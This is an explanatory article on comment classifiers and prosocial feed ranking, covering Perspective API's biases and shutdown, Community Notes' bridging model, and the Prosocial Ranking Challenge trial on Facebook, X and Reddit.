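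No single threshold suits everyone. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* found that when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for setting one for each demographic group. People of the same age or background evidently disagree a good deal about what is toxic.

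Perspective's toxicity scores are also hard to read as percentages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that three in ten readers would object.

### What the scores get wrong

A classifier can do well in testing and still measure the wrong thing. Jigsaw's score for nuance, meaning that a comment brings in several points of view or useful context, had an AUC of 0.88. Stray and colleagues dropped it from their feeds because in practice it mostly detected comment length, which they blame on poor training data. Testing on held-out comments may not reveal this fault, because if raters tend to label long comments as nuanced, a model that counts words will also score well.

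They also dropped the scores for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language, which flagged too many constructive comments. Someone can swear while giving good advice. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns in its Perspective plug-in instructions that friendly swearing easily crosses the standard toxicity threshold.

**Irony and missing context.** Jigsaw's raters saw each comment without the ones before or after it. "Great work, as always" could be praise or a sneer, depending on the comment it answers, and software could easily read Carl's "With all due respect, madam" as sincere. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues recommend showing raters the surrounding comments, but they do not measure how often sarcasm misled the raters or the software. Research on Perspective's older scores gives some idea of the problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it marked replies opposing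 hatred as hateful and missed hatred that relied on background knowledge. They also report that it read only the first 501 characters, so it could miss an insult at the end of a long comment.

The error can be large even when the language is fairly formal. In a study of tweets by members of Congress that Hartmann and colleagues describe, researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility. Perspective's highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged. Part of the gap arises because Perspective was designed to measure toxicity, which differs from political incivility.

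**Identity and dialect.** Older slides about Perspective, published by Data Council, show a simple model giving "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. The model had learned to treat the names of frequently attacked groups as signs of abuse because abusive comments mention them so often. The developers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia to correct the imbalance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, later research still found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Outsiders cannot tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts caused this, because Jigsaw did not document them fully.

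Perspective's toxicity scores can vary with the language of a comment. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test of one harmless sentence, in which a gay man says his comment might add something to the debate. Perspective rated it 30% likely to be toxic in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. One sentence is weak evidence, but *Toxic Bias* (2023) also found that the tool wrongly rated German text as more toxic. Perspective can also underrate abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

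All of these error rates are for toxicity. The bridging attributes are newer and outsiders have tested them much less, but they also depend on text read in isolation and on the judgement of a few raters. Their errors would be harder to notice, because people may complain when a harmless comment disappears but have no reason to suspect that the software scored a kind comment wrongly when it never moves up the page.

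### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It also says that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment systems of major publishers. A site that still relies on it needs a new classifier and new thresholds, because a score of 0.7 from one model may correspond to 0.4 from another.

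After Perspective closes, researchers will be unable to repeat work that relied on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined Perspective, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion. Nobody will be able to rerun Nextdoor's filter, or the two feeds that Stray and colleagues built on the bridging attributes, with the original scores. Exact repetition was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling each version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test sentences, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way, which roughly halved the number rated toxic.

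Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They also ask Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave raters. Developers can use the archive to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, but they cannot use it to score new comments. The labelled comments for the bridging attributes are still free to use, so a developer could train replacement classifiers for reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion. The dataset has no labels for personal story or affinity.

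The available substitutes for Perspective mostly detect harmful comments. Detoxify, a popular open model, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model at any time. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both comes with a clear statement of what it measures and lets users return to a fixed version. They also note that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. In real-world tests, Perspective was poor at detecting hate speech but better than models built by academics.

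### Hope speech and written descriptions

Research on hope speech uses the same steps to detect a single, broader quality. The term usually covers comments that encourage people, offer support, or promote peace and inclusion, and much of the work uses YouTube comments, including some in Tamil and Malayalam. "We will get through this together" would count even if it wasn't a reply to anyone. A platform that promoted only hope speech would miss much constructive disagreement, such as Ben's doubts about the cycle lane. Accuracy can mislead here because hopeful comments are usually a minority. If they make up 10% of a dataset, a program that labels every comment as not hopeful is right 90% of the time. F1 for the hopeful comments is more informative, and this program would score zero on it.

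A large language model can score comments without a labelled dataset if the developer describes the desired quality in ordinary words. One of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post counted as bridging if both ratings were at least 3, so a post with ratings of 5 and 2 failed. This is bridging by approval, but it uses the model's predictions of approval instead of votes from actual Republicans and Democrats.

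Another feed used the larger GPT-4o, with a page of instructions telling it to explain each post, check for sarcasm, and then judge a long list of qualities, including whether the post promoted trust or empathy across the political spectrum. Asking for an explanation first may help with irony, which a score based on a few phrases easily misses. The team still screened out posts with high sarcasm scores and posts that made little sense on their own.

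A weakness of this method is that developers can easily skip testing it. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the bridging ratings against human judgement. They did test the conventional classifier that identified posts about political or social issues. On tweets that people had labelled, it was right 89.3% of the time, with an F1 of 0.73. Without a similar test, nobody knows how often the bridging ratings would match the views of real partisans. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are well behind today's models, so a modern system might do better, but its developers would still need human labels to find out.

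Written descriptions let a developer change the definition in minutes and include the earlier comments in a thread. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this means whoever writes the instructions chooses the definition. A small change in wording can alter the results, and developers seldom keep a careful record of such changes.

### Communities approve of different things

Easily changed definitions matter partly because communities value different qualities. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined 11 million posts written in 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. They looked for features that made a post more likely to score in the top quarter of its community (scores are roughly upvotes minus downvotes). To separate the effect of wording from that of the poster's popularity, they compared posts by people with similar records in the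 same community. They also adjusted for the date and hour of posting.

Clear writing helped members of most communities. An increase of one standard deviation (SD) in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%, while the same increase in toxicity lowered them by 5%. The odds also fell by about 30% for each SD increase in the number of questions in a post. This is in some tension with Jigsaw's view of curiosity as a quality to promote, although many of those posts were probably narrow requests for help, and a question may be more welcome in a reply than in an opening post. As in any matched comparison, something unmeasured, such as an attached picture, may also have affected the scores.

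Goyal and colleagues then tested how well general prosocial qualities predict approval. They combined the scores from existing classifiers for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and used the result to identify posts with high vote scores. The AUC was 0.573, only a little better than guessing. A model that used a wide range of language features reached 0.654, and separate models for each community averaged 0.726. Members' votes are therefore a poor measure of how supportive a post is. Moderators have different priorities. In an earlier survey of 115 moderators, which Goyal and colleagues cite, 46% mentioned prosocial behaviour as something they wanted to encourage.

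People can upvote a comment because it is funny or states a popular opinion, so a compassion score may be accurate even if it agrees poorly with votes. But the low agreement means that a platform cannot use upvotes to check the score, and that one formula will suit some communities badly. The separate models gained most in communities with a distinctive way of writing, such as a forum for horror stories and one for players of Dungeons & Dragons. The general model did better in several communities built around memes and pictures, where the text carries less of the meaning.

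## Ranking supportive comments higher

A platform that scores comments for supportive or constructive qualities has to decide how to use the scores and how much weight to give them relative to predicted engagement. Some systems instead ignore wording and promote whatever people on opposing sides approve of.

### Reordering, replacing and adding

A prosocial score can reorder the items a person was about to see, replace some of them, or add others. Stray and colleagues used all three methods in their five feeds. Their browser extension took the platform's top 30 to 50 items and changed the selection before it appeared on screen.

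Two feeds only reordered the items. One sorted them by the average of their bridging attributes, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other sorted them by that average minus the average of their hostile attributes, such as insult and moral outrage. A third feed replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth replaced them with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. The fifth added news posts from 95 outlets on topics that interested the person.

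Reordering a feed is milder than replacing or adding items because everything stays in the feed and a reader willing to scroll can still find it. But if all 40 items in a feed are hostile, reordering can only move the least hostile one to the top. Replacing or adding items avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose where the new items come from, which gives the operator more editorial power.

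Reordering is the natural choice in a comment thread because a reply written for one post rarely makes sense under another. It can also have a large effect. If a thread has 1,000 comments and most readers look at ten, the order largely determines which comments people read.

### Weighing support against engagement

Few companies would ignore engagement altogether, so a practical ranking has to combine it with the prosocial score. One simple way is a weighted average:

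score = (1 − w) × E + w × (B − T)

E is predicted engagement, B is the prosocial score and T is toxicity, each from 0 to 1. The weight w runs from 0, which ranks comments by engagement alone, to 1, which ignores engagement.

Suppose three people comment on an article about a cycle lane. P mocks cyclists and will start a row. Q makes a fair argument with a good joke in it. R patiently answers another reader's question and will get few replies. The numbers in this example are invented.

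| Comment | E | B | T | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | **0.90** | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | **0.575** | 0.55 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.500 | **0.60** |

At w = 0.25, for example, Q scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.575, just above P. Q ranks first at weights from about 0.23 to 0.4, and R ranks first above that. A modest weight is therefore enough to replace the mockery in first place with a comment that people still want to discuss.

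If the formula didn't subtract toxicity (T), P would stay in first place until the weight reached about 0.42. R would then overtake it, and Q would never lead.

How much each half of the formula influences the ranking depends on how widely its values vary, as well as on the weight. In this example, E varies by only 0.5 between the comments, while B − T varies by 1.3, so at w = 0.5 the prosocial half has more than twice as much effect on the order. A platform that wants equal influence has to put both halves on a comparable scale first, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. It also has to cap E, because no reasonable weight would have shifted the few Facebook posts whose engagement scores reached a billion.

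The two reordering feeds that Stray and colleagues tested correspond to w = 1. Engagement still affected these feeds, because the extension sorted items that each platform's own ranking had already picked.

### Approval from both sides

Community Notes on X is the best-known system based on approval from opposing sides. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who helped build the system, recalls wanting notes on a topic as polarizing as COVID to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

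*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's original name, sets out the model. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater's intercept, iᵤ, measures how lenient that rater is. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ and fₙ, place the rater and the note on a single scale, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

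A newspaper could use this model for comments on the cycle lane, coding helpful ratings as 1 and unhelpful ones as 0. In this example, drivers have a viewpoint of +1 and cyclists −1, the overall mean is 0.5, and every rater has average leniency, so iᵤ is 0. Dina's suggestion of two loading bays has an intercept of 0.4 and a viewpoint of 0. A comment demanding that the council remove the lane has an intercept of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.4.

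| Comment | Predicted rating from a driver | Predicted rating from a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Two loading bays | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9 |
| Rip out the lane | 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

If 90 drivers and 10 cyclists rate both comments as predicted, the demand to rip out the lane averages 0.82, close to Dina's 0.9, so a simple vote would promote both. Community Notes instead uses only the intercept. It rates a note as helpful at 0.40 or above and as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and notes in between need more ratings. Under these thresholds, only Dina's comment would pass. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same thresholds in its replication of the system's core scorer.

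The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, with no data on who drives and who cycles. It starts with a large, mostly empty table of who rated what, and adjusts all the intercepts and viewpoints until its predictions are close to the real ratings. People who tend to rate alike end up on the same side of the scale.

The software also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints. When only drivers have rated a comment, their approval could mean that the comment is good or merely that it suits drivers. The lighter penalty on viewpoints pushes the software towards the second explanation. A high intercept therefore usually means that people at both ends of the scale approved.

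*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) proposes the same method for replies that rebut misinformation, which would extend it to ordinary comment threads. The paper stresses that the method needs only votes, so outsiders can check the results if the platform publishes its code and data, as X does for Community Notes.

The formula is standard. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that ordinary recommender systems also learn viewpoints or tastes for people and items. They use the match between the two to show people more of what suits them, whereas Community Notes sets the match aside and publishes notes based on the part of their ratings that the match doesn't explain. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) does use a note's viewpoint, to measure how polarized its ratings are, and a platform could find its most divisive comments the same way.

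X represents viewpoint with a single number to avoid fitting the model to chance patterns, and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. For now, the model can represent only one main division, such as the one between drivers and cyclists. If both groups dislike newcomers to the town, a comment insulting newcomers could look like common ground.

Few notes pass the test. Social Media Today cites one analysis which found that 73% of notes on political topics never appeared, and another which found that 85% of all notes never did. This is a serious problem for fact-checking, because readers see the misleading post without the correction. It matters less for promoting supportive comments, because a comment that fails the test can keep its ordinary place in the thread.

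Delay is a bigger obstacle to ranking comments by votes. A classifier can score a comment as soon as someone posts it, but most comments get few votes, and the discussion may end before enough people on both sides have rated anything. One of Stray and colleagues' feeds used predicted approval, which avoids the wait.

### X's pilot with ordinary posts

X has tried to extend this approach from notes to everyday posts. In June 2025, Coleman, by then a vice president of product, described a small American pilot to Axios (*X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on*, 2025). When early likes suggested a post appealed to people with different viewpoints, some Community Notes contributors saw a prompt beneath it. They rated the post and said what they thought of it, such as whether it was funny or helped unify people on a polarizing subject. X used its existing data to choose some of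 these raters for their range of viewpoints, and chose the rest at random. It planned to use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

The ratings did not affect how many people saw a post. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said only that it was "possible that in the future" the ratings could help spotlight such posts. In an update of 24 July 2025, quoted in The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*, X described the participants as a small, random group of contributors.

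X appears not to have gone further. According to its published description of the For You feed (X, 2026), a model based on Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI, ranks posts from followed accounts and strangers together. The ranking changes X has announced since then, such as its boost for replies from followed accounts, have other aims. In October 2026 Elon Musk, its owner, said the company was working to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a post may be a better sign of interest than an angry reply, but it does not show whether opponents would agree.

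### An experiment with news comments

Saltz and colleagues tested how readers respond when classifiers rank comments by their wording. They worked at Jigsaw, which built the classifiers. They recruited 500 American news readers, paid them $15 each and kept 460 after removing duplicate, rushed or faulty entries. Each person saw comments on two *New York Times* articles, first a list of the best restaurants in New York and then an opinion piece about political delusion.

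The restaurant list had 556 comments and the opinion piece 1,317, but participants saw only ten for each. A control group saw ten in the newspaper site's order. Three other groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Ranking therefore changed which comments participants read, not just their order, as it does in practice when people read only the top of a long thread. Participants scrolled through a mock-up on their phones for a minute or two, thinking aloud, and then rated the comment section.

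On the political article, constructive and curious comments made the comment section seem better on most measures. In the table, higher numbers mean more of the quality. Hostility is rated from 1 to 5 and the other qualities from 1 to 4.

| Readers' view of the political comments | Control | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
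| Others would treat me with respect | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 (not significant) |
| The section is informative | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| The information is trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| The comments are interesting | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

The significant differences range from about a third to a little over half of a standard deviation. Readers of the curious and constructive comments still thought a newcomer would probably meet hostility, and they were not significantly more likely than the control group to say they would read the comments on a similar article in future.

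Saltz and colleagues call the gain in respect from curious comments significant, but their main text gives p = .38. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the ranking had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The appendix gives p = .038, so the .38 is a misprint and the result is significant.

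The effect of ranking on respect is fragile, since it just missed significance (p = .058) when the researchers analysed both articles together. The gains in interest and the falls in expected hostility also have p-values not far below .05. The analysis corrected for comparing four rankings but not for testing eight measures, so one or two results with p-values this close to .05 could be due to chance. The gains in informativeness and trustworthiness are much firmer, with p-values of .001 or less.

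Readers of constructive comments also rated the commenters as more favourable towards Republican voters, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The question was about the commenters' attitudes, so the result does not show that readers themselves felt warmer towards anyone.

Personal stories made no significant difference on the political article, where some readers saw them as emotional or biased. People who read them were also less likely to say they would return than those who read curious or constructive comments.

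Ranking had much less effect on how readers rated the restaurant comments. Compared with the control group, ranking constructive comments higher raised informativeness by 0.36 points and ranking personal stories higher raised it by 0.31. No other difference from the control group was significant. A story about a good dinner can help someone choose where to eat, but questions were less useful. Readers who saw curious comments ranked higher found the section about half a point less informative than readers of the other two rankings did, and one complained that nobody was "really giving any information". Everyone saw the restaurant comments first, so the order of the tasks could explain part of the contrast between the articles.

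Many participants disliked long comments, which were most common in the constructiveness ranking. One found it "a little exhausting to read it all". A classifier that scores comments on specific, well-reasoned points will tend to favour long ones, so a site may need to limit length, show only the opening lines, or boost short comments. Saltz and colleagues also suggest combining qualities, such as promoting personal stories only when they are constructive too.

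The mock-up had no likes or replies, nobody posted a comment, and the study asked participants for their views right after they finished reading. Later studies followed people on real feeds for longer. Stray and colleagues found a very small drop in affective polarization over several months for all five feeds combined. A 2026 study of 2,000 Bluesky users by William Brady and colleagues found that redesigned rankings could curb the spread of toxic posts and make the feed more enjoyable, according to *Detox for Social Media* from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Neither study tested news comments, so it is still unknown how regular readers would respond if a site ranked all its comments this way.

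### Ranking by values that users choose

The difference between the political and restaurant articles suggests that no single formula will suit every reader or subject. Several recent projects therefore let users decide what to promote.

*Alexandria* (2025) presents a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as they read. It offers a library of 78 values, two of which are wisdom and usefulness (*The Ranking Effect*, 2025). To save the user from going through them all, the extension first suggests a varied handful. The user can uprank, downrank or ignore each one, then adjust its strength with a slider or search the library for others. A language model judges how much each post expresses the chosen values.

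Such a system can fail at several points. The user may misunderstand a value, the model may misjudge a post, or the weights may not reflect what the user meant. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested the whole process by reranking people's own feeds according to basic human values, psychologists' term for broad aims such as security and benevolence. In the first study, each reranked feed followed a single value that mattered to the participant, and participants could tell it apart from their engagement-based feed more often than expected by chance. Noticeable changes are a necessary first step, but this result doesn't show that reading a more benevolent feed makes people happier or kinder.

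Letting users choose how comments are ranked also lets people who enjoy a fight rank polite comments lower. Those who would benefit most from a calmer feed may be the least likely to ask for one, and many people never open a settings page, so the default ranking matters a great deal.

### MySky

MySky, formerly GreenEarth, is a Bluesky feed whose default ranking favors constructive content. Bluesky's open technology lets anyone publish a ranking for others to use. Jonathan Stray, who led the five-feed trial, created MySky with Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that it had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. AT Protocol's *MySky*, which Stray wrote that September, gives the same figure for daily users.

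A settings panel shows the feed's three stages in order. The first sets where the feed looks for posts. In a screenshot from *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), 30% of posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts across the network. Raising one share lowers the others.

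In the second stage, ranking, MySky predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post, and separately scores how constructive the post is. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the constructiveness score, while generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it, much like B − T in the formula above. Both sliders start at 0.50, which corresponds to w = 0.5. A user who turns constructiveness down gets nearly an ordinary engagement feed. Anger does not automatically count against a post, because the makers want to keep disagreement that helps people relate to one another.

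The third stage penalizes repeated authors and topics so that no single one fills the feed. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and what determined its position.

MySky's number of users shows that a constructive feed can attract an audience, but it doesn't measure how many of them move the sliders or whether the feed changes how they feel or write. Stray cites his earlier trial as evidence that bridging feeds reduce polarization, but that trial assigned people to fixed rankings. MySky's users choose to join, can change the settings, and may already have been looking for calmer conversation.

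The constructiveness score also builds on Perspective's classifiers, so MySky may need another source of scores once that service closes. The team plans to add a language model that scores posts against a user's written request, such as one for political news with less outrage. In the longer term, it hopes to identify groups within a community that don't address each other's points, and to promote posts that each group responds to well. The feed now ranks posts only by their wording. With this change, it would also use approval across viewpoints, and the groups could differ from place to place, for example between Philadelphia and Lagos.

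## Field experiments with changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit

In the largest trial of prosocial ranking so far, Stray and colleagues tested five new feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the American presidential election of November 2024. Among the 9,386 participants, affective polarization fell very slightly, well-being did not change, and people reported a slightly worse experience online. Other experiments on X and Facebook give some idea of why the effects were so small and whether they would grow if a platform changed everyone's feed at once.

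### How the extension changed people's feeds

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition. Researchers submitted 21 ranking methods, and judges chose eight finalists. The organisers could afford to test five feeds. They tested three from the competition and two of their own, which rank items by Jigsaw's bridging attributes. Jigsaw partly funded the tests of those two.

| Feed | What the extension did | Where it worked |
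|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted items by their average score for reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, affinity and personal story | Posts and comments |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Sorted items by the same average minus a penalty for hostile qualities such as insults, stereotyping and moral outrage | Posts and comments |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations about liberals or conservatives, such as a well-known liberal doubting immigration | Posts in the main feed |
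| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected voters of both parties to value | Posts in the main feed |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets on topics the person already read about, up to 15% of the day's posts | Posts in the main feed |

Each feed had between 1,300 and 1,450 users. A control group about twice that size kept the platforms' own rankings.

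When a participant opened one of the platforms in the Chrome browser, the extension fetched the first batch of items, usually 50, and sent their text to the team's server. Half a second later the server returned the new selection. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were, and anyone who scrolled past the batch saw the platform's own ranking again. The control group's feeds also went to the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay.

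The two bridging feeds moved a typical item about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. They were also the only feeds that reordered comment threads, so they are the most relevant to supportive comments. But the team measured the effect of reordering posts and comments together, so how much reordering the comments contributed is unknown.

Both bridging feeds started on 6 September 2024. Software delays held up the other three, which started a month later on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. The team surveyed participants when they joined, in the week before the election, and again in January 2025, just before the inauguration. The pre-election survey therefore reached users of the three later feeds only a week or two after their Facebook feeds had changed. By the last survey, people had been using their new feeds for about three to four months. (The six months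 that the paper gives as the trial's length run on into February.)

### Who stayed in the trial

The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly on recruitment. To qualify, people had to use Chrome on a computer and do at least 30% of their social media browsing there. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept it installed for at least a week. The pre-election survey received 5,700 responses and the last one 3,739, which is 40% of those 9,386 people and 22% of everyone who installed the extension. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registered plan had allowed for up to 12,000 people at the end. Participants earned $5 for each of the two later surveys, and the team suspects that many left because they were unsure when the money would arrive.

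Dropout can bias a trial if the treatment drives some people away. The treatment cannot have caused the early losses here, because the extension left every feed in its usual order for at least the first 14 days. Later, the share of people who completed a follow-up survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between those with new feeds and the control group. The team also used traits such as education, income and party to predict who would answer, and the prediction worked about equally well in both groups.

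The comparison between the groups is therefore probably fair, but the participants were not typical social media users. They were willing to leave a research extension on their computers for weeks or months, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who use these platforms only on their phones, where they may see a different mix of posts, could not take part.

### Small changes in polarization and trust

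The team had planned to judge the five feeds together. For each survey outcome, it compared the change in people's answers after they got a new feed with the change in the control group's answers over the same period.

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines the gap between people's two feeling-thermometer ratings with a similar gap in how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The data are compatible with a true fall of about 0.003 to 0.05 SD. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, but this change alone was just short of statistical significance at the usual .05 level.

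People felt warmer toward the other party by 0.025 SD and colder toward their own by 0.028 SD, though neither change was significant by itself. Roughly half of the fall in polarization may therefore have come from people thinking less of their own party. Their trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues note that the thermometer gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points undoes around two and a half years of growth. The change is still too small for anyone to notice, since a fall of 0.027 SD would take a person from the exact middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. Support for partisan violence, beliefs about how far opponents support it, and empathy with the other party did not change. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization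 leads to support for violence or for undemocratic practices.

The team registered ten primary outcomes, which is a further reason for caution, because at least one could easily be significant by luck. A strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from .05 to .005. The paper does not mention any such correction. Judging from the published margins of error, the p-value for polarization is about .02 or .03, so that result would fail the stricter test, though the fall in reported experience would pass.

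The correction may be too strict, since several of the outcomes overlap. Polarization also fell in all five groups, which would be unlikely if the feeds had no effect. However, the team compared all five groups with the same control group, so an unusual control group could have produced five similar results.

The effect may also depend on X. When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, the estimate shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. But when it kept people who used X for five minutes a week or less, the estimate returned to 0.027 SD. These estimates are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion about which platform mattered most.

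### Promoting constructive content with and without demoting hostility

The results for each feed are less certain than the combined ones because each group was much smaller. Figures in this table are in standard deviations, and bold marks the significant ones. Depending on the outcome, a negative number means less polarization, a worse experience or lower well-being.

| Feed | Polarization | Reported experience | Well-being |
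|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 |

Uprank Bridging, which comes closest to only promoting supportive and constructive comments, had no significant effect on polarization. The version that also demoted hostile items reduced polarization by 0.042 SD and raised social trust by 0.097 SD.

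Demoting hostility could plausibly make this difference. Suppose someone writes, "My heart goes out to every shopkeeper those selfish cyclists have ruined." Uprank Bridging could move the comment up because it expresses compassion. The other feed would also reward the compassion, but it would subtract points for the insult and the generalisation about cyclists. Its penalties had the same total weight as its rewards. Half of the penalty weight was for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity, and the other half was for fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation.

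However, the trial did not show that the two feeds had different effects. Their estimates differ by 0.027 SD. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that if both feeds worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four or five. The true effect of Uprank Bridging could be anything from a fall of about 0.05 SD to a rise of about 0.02 SD. With so few users, a feed needed a true effect of around 0.05 SD to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The trial therefore leaves open whether promoting constructive content works by itself.

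Add News, which did not score posts for hostility, reduced polarization by as much as the feed that demoted hostility. It drew half of its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right. In an earlier experiment, Facebook users were asked to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, and polarization also fell, by 0.03 SD, according to Stray and colleagues. How the added news had this effect is unclear. Participants did no better than the control group at telling real headlines from altered ones, but the test was crude, with only five headlines per survey.

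Diverse Approval, the feed most like Community Notes, had the smallest effect on polarization. This may be because the language model's untested predictions were inaccurate, rather than because the idea is flawed.

The supplement reports 40 survey results, covering eight measures for each of the five feeds. Five are significant at the .05 level, and chance alone would produce about two. So any one of the five could be luck, including the 0.042 SD effect of the feed that both demoted hostility and promoted constructive content.

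### Well-being, experience and time spent

No feed in the trial significantly changed well-being, as measured by the WHO-5. The combined estimate is close to zero and precise enough that an average effect larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. That is less than one point out of 100 if the WHO-5 has an SD of 20 points. The effects of single feeds could be slightly larger, up to about 0.07 SD. Answers to a weekly in-feed question about whether the platform made people feel angry, sad or disgusted also showed no difference, but few people responded.

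Reported experience worsened by 0.038 SD on an index combining answers to four questions. The team asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline, and neither bridging feed had a significant effect.

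Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news lowers people's mood, that posts contradicting people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better, since Add News pushed other posts down without removing any. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it had no chance to test the feeds on users and improve them before the trial. A company would normally do this, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

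The paper reports that people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 19 more on X (about 11%). The percentages are this large because participants spent only a few minutes a day on these sites in their browsers. The team doesn't know why time on X increased.

These figures are meant to cover all five feeds, but they match the results for the two bridging feeds alone to within a thousandth of a minute. This is probably because the statistical model compared people only with others who had reached the same day of the trial on the same date. Most of the control group started on the same date as the two bridging feeds, so the model had few control participants to compare with people on the three later feeds. When the feeds are analyzed separately, Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, while the other four increased it.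 A simple average of the five results is a rise of about 0.13 minutes, compared with the published 0.32.

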